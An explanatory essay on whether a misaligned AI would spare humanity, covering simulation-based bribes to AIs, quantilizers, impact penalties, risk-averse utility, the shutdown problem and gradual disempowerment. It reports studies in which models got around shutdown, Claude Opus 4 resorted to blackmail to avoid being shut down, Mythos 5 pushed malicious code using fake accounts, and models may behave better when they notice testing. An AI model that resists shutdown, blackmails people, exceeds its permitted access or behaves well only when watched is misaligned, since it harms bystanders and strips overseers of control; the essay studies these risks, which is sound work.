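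Some of the AIs might also be aligned with human interests. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which this makes a world with many AIs safer than a world with one. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many, about 20 per cent of them will be aligned, and these can bargain for a fifth of the resources on humanity's behalf. Most people would much prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them.

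Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this result. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. It might be easy for misaligned AIs to kill everyone even with aligned ones around, much as a few arsonists can burn down a town full of firefighters. And alignment might make AIs less capable, so that the aligned ones get a smaller share.

The model also treats each AI's alignment as independent of the others'. Developers often use similar training methods, so if those methods fail for one AI, they may fail for nearly all. In the extreme case, there would be a 20 per cent chance that all the AIs were aligned and an 80 per cent chance that none were, so people would be no safer with a thousand AIs than with one.

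*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) points out that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't, for example by inspecting each other's code. This would make peace among AIs more likely and reduce the risk of people dying in a war between them. It would help people directly only if some AI cared enough to bargain for them. Otherwise, AIs that could trust each other completely might divide up the Earth and leave none of it to us.

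### Payment from outside

In the remaining proposals, someone beyond the AI's reach would reward it for sparing us. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Christiano mentions that humanity, if it survives, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over and reward those that behave kindly. Matolcsi develops the idea in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

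Suppose humanity succeeds at alignment, spreads through space, and runs many convincing simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. If a simulated AI changes its own code so that it will never harm the people on its Earth, and does this before making itself much smarter, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it could have a reason to keep people alive.

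Let q be the probability an AI gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gains 10 planets if it is being tested and loses one planet, the Earth, if it is not. It should spare them if

10 × q > 1 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The argument works even for an AI that only wants paperclips, since it can make more of them on 10 planets than on one.

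But an AI that spared people might also have to delay its expansion, and could lose much more than a planet by doing so. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would deprive it of at most one part in 100 million of the resources within reach, allowing for the chance that aliens reach some of them first. Successful humans would have to give enough in return to make up for this loss, and the amount depends on how often humans succeed.

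Many physicists think that quantum events continually split the universe into branches in which different things happen. In some of these branches, humanity might solve alignment, while in others it fails. An AI in a failed branch could spare its humans because it expected successful humans elsewhere to reward AIs that did so. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side can contact or affect the other, and each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. If the AI values resources equally in every branch, the successful humans break even with it by offering the following shares of what they own:

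| Share of branches in which humans succeed | Share of their resources they must offer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | Nearly everything |

If humans succeed in even one branch in a hundred, a small minority of the humans there could fund the scheme. Matolcsi has promised to contribute, and hopes that an AI will one day read the post and take it as evidence that others would too. A commenter doubted that such promises would last, comparing them to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books, which the child ignores after growing up. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune.

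Soares thinks that successful branches may be far too rare. A 50 per cent estimate of humanity's chances usually expresses ignorance, so it doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in half of the branches. If you don't know whether a bridge can carry a lorry, you might put the chance at 50 per cent, but the bridge will either hold in nearly all the branches or collapse in nearly all of them. Similarly, if alignment is too hard for a civilisation like ours, we may need a long run of lucky accidents to survive. If survival required 75 quantum coin tosses to all land the right way, humans would succeed in about one branch in 38 sextillion, and everything those survivors owned wouldn't be enough to buy one star for each of the other branches.

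Matolcsi replied that we should also count branches that separated from ours decades or centuries ago. Tiny accidents affect who is born, so there could be many branches with wiser leaders or better researchers. Soares agreed that the odds improve if we include earlier splits, but said the survivors in those branches would have many more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi also argued that if chance really had so little effect on the outcome, one person's work on AI safety could hardly affect it either, and Soares should be buying mosquito nets instead. This seems a fair reason to doubt the figure of 75 coin tosses, though it doesn't establish the right figure.

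Soares thinks that even if there were plenty of survivors, they might prefer to fill their planets with happy people rather than give those planets to a paperclip maker. They would also have to offer the AI more than everyone else who wanted something from it. For example, an AI in another branch might offer to make paperclips there in return for staples here. Matolcsi answers that a few people who strongly wanted to save their counterparts would be enough. That seems right if the trade would take a millionth of the survivors' resources, but not if it would take a hundredth.

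Soares had claimed that simulators could not imitate real AIs accurately enough for the simulators' offers to count, but Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise while they were working out the terms of a bet. Soares still thinks it is simpler to imagine aliens who meet the AI in space and buy us from it. Aliens willing to give the AI two stars for leaving us one could instead buy us for one star and give us the other. Our fate would then depend on what the aliens wanted us for, and Soares expects the result to be strange more often than nice.

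Aliens might also accept copies of people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them later. It could then kill everyone and use the Earth's resources at full speed while still having something to sell. Matolcsi would offer 10 planets for leaving people physically alive but only two for preserving them as uploads, to give the AI a reason to leave them physically alive.

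The scheme would protect people much less during a takeover. An AI would lose roughly one of its 10 planets for every billion people it killed, but would gain far more by improving its chance of gaining control of the universe. It might also ignore the possibility of simulations, just as many people who are shrewd about politics and money would never give up property because of an argument about simulators.

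Matolcsi's offer is most attractive to an AI that wants something limited, such as its own survival. If such an AI takes over a simulated world and then hands power to a successor that is aligned with humanity, Matolcsi would guarantee its survival outside the simulation. If it keeps power but spares people, he would give it a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and if it harms them needlessly, at most 25 per cent. In the real world, the AI would lose very little by handing over power, because the successor could protect it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would lose nearly the whole universe by doing the same.

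## Can an AI's goals be limited so that it leaves people alone?

An AI that always prefers more of something will have some use for the land, sunlight and materials that people need. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a capable AI from pursuing its goal without limit. Some designs limit how much it tries to achieve or how much it may change. Others forbid certain acts, or make the AI willing to shut down when asked.

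### Satisficers and quantilizers

Suppose an AI manages a town's bakery, and its utility is the number of loaves it bakes in a day. It has four possible plans, and we know how often human managers would choose each one.

A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s for people who settle for "good enough". A quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from the actions people would ordinarily take. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one at random, weighted by how often people choose it.

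| Plan | Loaves a day | How often human managers choose it | Maximiser | Satisficer (at least 150 loaves) | Quantilizer (top 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 60% | Never | Never | Never |
| Repair the oven | 150 | 30% | Never | Possibly | Never |
| Add a night shift | 200 | 9.99% | Never | Possibly | 99.9% of the time |
| Seize the town's flour and electricity | 10,000 | 0.01% | Always | Possibly | 0.1% of the time |

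The satisficer does not need to seize anything, but its rule allows it to, because 10,000 loaves also exceeds the threshold of 150. The threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the satisficer picks.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, raised the related objection in 2011 that a satisficer might build a maximiser. A program that bakes as much bread as possible would easily reach the threshold, and writing one might take less effort than running the bakery well. The usual reply is that a satisficer has no reason to prefer this plan to repairing the oven. That is correct when ordinary plans are good enough, but if the owners raised the threshold to 5,000 loaves, only extreme plans would remain. Even with a low threshold, the satisficer's safety depends on the order in which it considers plans.

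A quantilizer's rule does settle how it chooses, and this gives it a guarantee:

probability that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ (1/q) × probability that people would take it

If human managers seize a town's supplies once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 per cent of their decisions, ranked by how well they serve its goal, does so at most once in 1,000. The designers don't need to know in advance which plans are harmful, as long as people rarely choose them.

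However, small risks add up. If the quantilizer made a fresh choice every day, it would have a 31 per cent chance of seizing the supplies at least once in a year. Its safety also depends on what people ordinarily do. Some programmers try to build very powerful AIs, so a quantilizer that imitated programmers could make such attempts more likely. And because a quantilizer chooses from plans people would think of, it can't accomplish a task that needs a plan no one would think of.

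### Penalties for side effects

Designers could let the AI maximise but charge it for whatever else it changes:

score = loaves − λ × number of people the plan affects

Here λ is the penalty for each person a plan affects. Suppose the seizure affects 5,000 people, the night shift four, and the oven repair one. If λ is 1, the seizure still scores highest, with 5,000. If λ is 3, the seizure scores −5,000 and the night shift scores highest, with 188. If λ is 100, the penalty for every change is larger than the gain, so the AI does nothing. The right value of λ also depends on how many loaves a plan could produce. A plan that affected the same 5,000 people but produced a million loaves would score highest even if λ were 100.

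The designers also have to decide what to compare the results with. If the AI compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. If it compares the world with what would have happened without it, it may undo its own good work. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot earns the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

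Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorems about power and reward functions, proposed penalising changes in the AI's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Control of the town's electricity would help with almost any goal, so the AI would receive a large penalty for seizing it. This addresses the danger more directly than counting affected people. But the AI might avoid the penalty by building a helper and giving it the power, if the helper's abilities did not count as the AI's own.

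### Bounded and risk-averse utility

A large enough prize can outweigh any fixed penalty, so some designs limit how much a prize can be worth. For example, the bakery AI could get a utility of 1 for baking at least 150 loaves and 0 for baking fewer. It would then gain nothing more by baking 10,000. But as Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, such an AI can still gain by making success more certain. If the oven works 99.9 per cent of the time, the AI has a reason to build a second oven, then a private power station, and then to keep away anyone who might interfere.

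Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose a bounded utility function that would make an AI easier to bargain with:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value to the AI. If α is 0.01, the first $100 adds 0.63 to the AI's utility. Going from $1,000 to owning the universe adds less than 0.00005.

Suppose a misaligned AI can rebel, ending up with the universe if it wins and nothing if it loses. People offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates instead. Winning gives it a utility of almost exactly 1, so it cooperates if

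x > (1/α) × ln[P(payment) / (P(payment) − P(victory))]

where P(payment) is the probability it gives to people keeping their promise.

| AI's chance of victory | Chance that people pay | Payment needed if α is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | About $81 |
| 50% | 51% | About $394 |
| 80% | 95% | About $185 |
| 90% | 99% | About $240 |
| 99.9% | 99% | No amount is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill use the example in the second row and calculate that $394 is about 10 cents a day. In the same situation, an AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than 98 per cent of the universe. Anna Salamon presented the same basic idea earlier in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on Carl Shulman's work. She imagined an AI that estimates its chance of escaping from its box at 80 per cent, as in the third row.

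The most serious problem is in the last row. An AI that is nearly certain of victory will rebel if it trusts its own strength more than it trusts people. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to pay earlier, weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help align the stronger ones. Risk aversion would therefore protect people mainly in the period when bargaining could work even without it, though it would greatly reduce how much people had to offer.

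Too much risk aversion also causes trouble, because the AI might steal $10 with near certainty rather than work for a likely $394. Thornley and MacAskill note that an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to remove a tiny risk of a fate even worse than extinction. They therefore advise companies not to combine risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

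Rewarding an AI for good work also motivates it only where people can check the work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AIs some of the things their developers didn't intend them to want, if these take little to provide, so that they can concentrate on helping with work that is hard to check.

Researchers have begun to test whether training can make models risk-averse. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The best training method increased how often it chose the safe option from 2.45 per cent to about 67 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed to choose the safe option in about a third of cases, so a model trained this way might still attempt a takeover.

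Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave like a character who is "risk-averse, not timid". In one test question, a model with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first carries a 14 per cent chance of losing all the money and otherwise adds $28,000. The second carries a 22 per cent chance of losing it all and otherwise adds $890,000. The target answer is the first.

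When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of such questions, their two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained directly on gambles. The two Gemma models showed no such advantage, and one became too cautious on every question meant to measure exactly how risk-averse it was. These results suggest that a general description can work better than examples in some models, but a model's answers about imaginary money are weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to gain power.

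### Absolute prohibitions

A rule such as "do not kill" removes forbidden plans before the AI compares the others, so no number of loaves can make up for a death:

choose the plan with the highest utility, among plans where P(the AI kills someone) ≤ ε

If ε, the permitted chance that an action kills someone, is zero, the AI can hardly do anything, since even sending out a bread van might lead to a pedestrian being hit. If ε is one in a million, an AI that takes a million actions at that limit has a 63 per cent chance of killing someone.

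The rule also has to define killing. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farms, people starve without any robot attacking them. A broader rule, "do not let anyone die", would cover starvation but give the AI a reason to take over hospitals and keep people off roads. Yudkowsky has long warned that if we forbid an optimiser's best plan, it will look for the most similar plan we forgot to forbid. An AI forbidden to kill people might sterilise them instead, and humanity would be extinct within about a century.

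People usually follow rules without looking for such loopholes because they understand and accept the rules' purpose. Developers of current models rely on something similar. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI revised its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version starts from being faithful to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

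Good judgement would close many of the loopholes in a rule against killing if the AI also cared about the reason for the rule.

### Accepting shutdown

If people could always switch a faulty AI off, they could correct mistakes in all of these designs. Building a capable AI that allows this is called the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), focuses on cases where an AI is about to cause an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the AI should shut down when asked and should not try to prevent the request, while otherwise pursuing its goals competently.

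Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from being asked to shut down. His dog would like to eat what it finds in the street, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. An AI could similarly treat a shutdown request as a warning.

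Suppose an AI has a plan that it values at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe. It puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, so the plan is worth about 9. Then people ask it to shut down. If they are 50 times as likely to ask when the plan will cause a catastrophe than when it won't, the chance of catastrophe rises to nearly 5 per cent and the plan is worth about −38, so the AI does better by shutting down.

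Thorstad's solution works only if the AI dislikes the same catastrophes as people do and thinks they may have noticed something it missed. If it thinks people are just as likely to ask it to shut down when its plan is fine, it learns nothing from the request. If it is completely indifferent to those catastrophes, it learns only that someone is about to interfere with its plan. Thorstad says that defenders of the shutdown problem would have to argue that AIs will be this indifferent. That is a fair criticism of the theorem, but anyone relying on his solution would have to argue that AIs will care.

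Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. This is a good reason to expect training to carry over to new situations, though it doesn't establish how far.

Designers could also make an agent put less weight on how long it runs. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a grid. In his example, an agent has two moves and can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button if that gets it more coins. The specially trained agent presses it about half the time, even if the extra moves would lead to a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax" and thinks it could be very high. The tax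 should matter less in jobs where people decide how long the AI runs.

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) also proposes a limit of this kind, which is to build an AI that values its own survival only as far as survival serves its goals. A paperclip maximiser already fits that definition, because it would value survival only as a means of making paperclips. Mao adds a constraint that would stop the AI from including its own existence in its plans, but accepts that the formal definition does not correspond directly to the networks developers train today.

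The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes a superintelligence that holds back before anyone asks it to stop. It would take disagreement seriously, try small steps first and seek the approval of people and other AIs. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than the students do but accepts that one of them might be right. He also suggests that it might view humans as a nature lover views wild animals. A commenter objected that this attitude could give the AI almost unlimited licence to "manage" us, as wardens manage a park.

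### What present systems show

Current models do not reliably accept shutdown, although some of the failures seem to come from unclear instructions. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

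When models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a separate study, Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and all three complied. Thorstad reasonably concludes that this is weak evidence of any general drive to survive.

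Confusion about instructions cannot explain every case. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. When the researchers had closed off ethical ways of preventing the shutdown, it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, according to Mao. In a statement that Axios reported in November 2026, Anthropic said it now trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

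In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no damage. The model was running without the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and AISI says the public does not get such models in this form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic still considered the model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

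*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the attack rate.

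A model can therefore recognise a harm and cause it anyway. This makes GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer less reassuring than Thorstad found it. But Mythos 5 was apparently trying to complete the task it had been given, so the incident is not evidence that it was seeking power for itself.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If the models behaved better because they noticed the test, they might behave worse when they believed an opportunity to attack was real.

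Evidence like this can show that a training method sometimes fails, but it can't prove that the method will work on a far stronger AI. If a model behaved well in 1,000 independent tests, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in similar situations. But a real chance to take over the world would not be a similar situation, and nobody can safely test an AI by giving it one. A weak AI that accepts its limits may also behave just like one that merely knows it would lose a fight, until they become stronger.

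### Would a harmless AI be replaced?

Even if AIs with no interest in destroying humanity were easy to build, they might not protect us for long, because developers would keep replacing them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine very intelligent AIs that leave the Earth immediately without harming anyone. AI companies would have gained nothing from these AIs, so they would design others that stayed and did something useful.

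A milder version of this pressure applies to AIs that do useful work under limits. A bakery whose quantilizer drew from the top half of human plans would bake about 150 loaves on an average day and seize the town's supplies about once in 5,000 days. A competitor whose quantilizer drew from only the top tenth would bake about 200 loaves but be five times as likely to seize the supplies. The competitor would keep the extra profit, while the rest of the town would bear most of the harm from a seizure.

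The more useful work a limit prevents, the more reason companies have to replace the limited AI. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as others, so companies would have little reason to replace them. Customers and governments can also punish developers whose models misbehave, so competition may favour safer AIs when the failures are visible. Competition would do much less to remove an AI that behaved well only until it could overpower people.

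A limit that worked in one AI would not be enough to keep people safe in the long run. Every later AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also need working limits, or something would have to stop people from building AIs without them. A powerful AI could stop them, but it would then be deciding what humanity may build.

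## If people survived, would they still have any power?

An AI could leave everyone alive and still make all the important decisions. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes "loss of control" from "loss of autonomy". In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power, but people may keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. In a loss of autonomy, AIs are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The paper counts loss of autonomy as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, but does not count loss of control alone.

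### Forms of survival without power

An AI might keep the Earth, or part of it, as a reserve for people and use the rest of the universe itself. Soares would consider this a catastrophe because of what people could otherwise have done elsewhere. Under the definitions in *AI Survival Stories*, what people lost would depend on how the AI ran the reserve. If they still chose their own work, partners and religion, they would have lost control but not autonomy. If the AI decided who could have children, they would probably have lost both.

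People might instead live in a small settlement somewhere else, such as Soares's asteroid or alien zoo. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman replied that a small share of the universe need not mean primitive technology or confinement to one solar system. But an AI that wanted only to keep the species going might move a few thousand people and let the rest die, which nearly everyone would call a catastrophe even if the settlers lived well.

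People disagree about whether someone who has been uploaded has survived. Greenblatt does not count it as killing if an AI freezes everyone's brains and revives the people later. Soares counts restoration by aliens as one of several "exotic afterlives" and would still say that humanity had died. Even someone who agrees with Greenblatt has reason to worry about control, because whoever runs the computer can pause, copy or edit the people on it.

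The most appealing version is a comfortable life under AI rule, which people in the industry call "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes meeting AI developers in San Francisco who consider it one of the better outcomes available. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if we were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds the prospect close to dystopian, because it is unclear what democracy would mean in such a world, most of humanity would never have agreed to it, and nobody has explained how people would stay useful to one another.

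A few people would not regard human extinction as a catastrophe if something better replaced us. Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Davis that describes humans as "an intermediary step", but says this view does not seem common.

### A remnant or the whole future

Soares and his critics disagree about how much it would matter if some people survived. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of stars people can use, keeping one star out of 10²¹ preserves almost none of that value. But keeping one star could preserve nearly all the value if the most important thing is that the eight billion people alive today aren't killed.

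Shulman thought it important to be accurate about the danger of death because most people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If that is false, Shulman said, telling people so means scaring them to win their support on something they care about less. He compared it to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody.

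Soares doubted that most people would still put themselves and their loved ones first if they thought about it carefully. He also said he meant "death" literally, not as a metaphor for lost galaxies, because he saw no plausible future for humanity in which people did not actually die. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with poor technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. This second answer is stronger because it makes the charge of misleading people depend on whether an AI would spare them, which Soares and Christiano already disagree about.

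The answer makes less difference to how worried they are. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and that he also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. His public warnings often cover both losses. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Christiano gave a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment stops people living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. Readers can't tell from that figure how likely they are to die.

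### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could cause this, even if AI improves only in small steps.

Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A factory that needs workers has to pay them enough to come back the next day. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people easily overlook how much depends on their being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

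In the economy, AI becomes cheaper than people at one job after another, and firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages then make up less of the economy, so companies have less reason to produce what people want. At first this might cause only what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs.

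If people's share of all income shrinks, they can end up able to buy less even while their income grows. Suppose people receive 90 per cent of all income, and AI-run firms that reinvest everything receive the other 10 per cent. If people's income grows by 3 per cent a year and the firms' income by 30 per cent, then after 30 years people have more than twice their original income but less than 1 per cent of the total. If the firms' demand for land has meanwhile made food ten times as expensive, people who spend the same share of their income on food can buy only about a quarter as much.

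People could avoid this if they owned the AI-run firms, but they would then depend on a state to protect their property. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that could tax machines and staff its ministries with them would need its citizens much less. An automated force might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some of their rulers have been able to ignore the public for decades. Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, though it was already a democracy when it found oil.

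Culture has so far spread through human minds, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended not to last. If AIs write most of what people read and keep them company, ideas may spread more because they hold attention or suit other AIs. People may then find it harder to notice what they are losing or to organise against it.

Each of these changes makes the others worse. Companies that grow rich from automation can fund lobbying and media that favour more automation, and the resulting laws make them richer. All of this could happen even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its company or ministry asked.

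Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, which they consider an existential catastrophe in itself. With enough disempowerment, people might not be able to keep themselves alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people can't afford what they need to survive. It could end like Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which solar panels displace farms. But for unemployment to lead to extinction, governments would also have to stop supporting people, private charity would have to fail, and nobody could be able to take land back. The argument therefore supports disempowerment much better than extinction.

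### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls dangers of this kind accumulative because they build up slowly, like a financial crisis, unlike decisive risks such as a nuclear holocaust, which happen all at once. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, surveillance, security failures, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

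Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. Expectations can also change events. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a widely believed warning about AI could similarly provoke resistance long before machines could replace everyone. Jedlička expects major social conflict and more possible outcomes than the gradual scenarios allow.

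There is already some opposition. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Such opposition may not last. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to a different critic, could not think of a good example of a country permanently banning automation in an industry because of labour unrest. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England. The nearest exception they found is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy relies on it.

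Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting. But the usual forms of resistance, such as strikes, boycotts and withheld taxes, work because somebody needs the workers, customers or taxpayers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, while people were still needed but their losses were still small and easy to tolerate.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a related difficulty for the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a government forbids AI development in any year when it would add more than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If each year adds half a point, the chance rises by 20 points in 40 years without anyone breaking the rule. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem. They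 answer that an ideal version would limit the total risk and account for how this year's development makes later development harder to stop.

### Alive but badly off

Vredenburgh also suggests that people might survive indefinitely with very low welfare, because competition with AIs left too few resources for each person. Such a decline could be slow, or it could be sudden, as in Cappelen and colleagues' example of a nuclear war whose survivors live at bare subsistence. They also point out that slow change can lead to extinction, if AIs gather power over many years and only then kill everyone.

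Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of existential risk leaves out long-term low welfare, but they doubt that this outcome is likely. If people controlled the AIs or lived peacefully alongside them, it is hard to see why people would stay poor, unless controlling the AIs used up most of their resources. If AIs controlled people, Cappelen and colleagues think the AIs would have to keep people poor on purpose. An AI that took people's resources for its own use would have no reason to leave them enough to live on, so it would keep taking until they died.

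That reply works for an AI that is completely indifferent to people, but not for one that wants humanity to survive and does not care how well anyone lives. Such an AI would keep people alive in whatever way used the fewest resources, perhaps in Greenblatt's shelters after the oceans had boiled. It could make them miserable without wanting to. An AI that still needed some human labour could also have a reason to keep its workers fed and little more. Long-term misery therefore seems less far-fetched than Cappelen and colleagues suggest, particularly if the faint concern that Christiano hopes for is concern for survival alone.

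### Handing over control on purpose

People might also give up power deliberately. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

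Other AI leaders had publicly criticised the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, had argued in a Harvard lecture that much of the industry expects AI to take over running governments and companies. Ball said people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Elon Musk, by contrast, recently repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors".

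Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements that he supports a handover.

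Amodei's distinction offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which happens one task at a time. A country could keep its parliament and elections while AIs drafted the laws, ran the banks and advised every voter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People would then still have the formal right to overrule the AIs, but no good way of knowing when they should.

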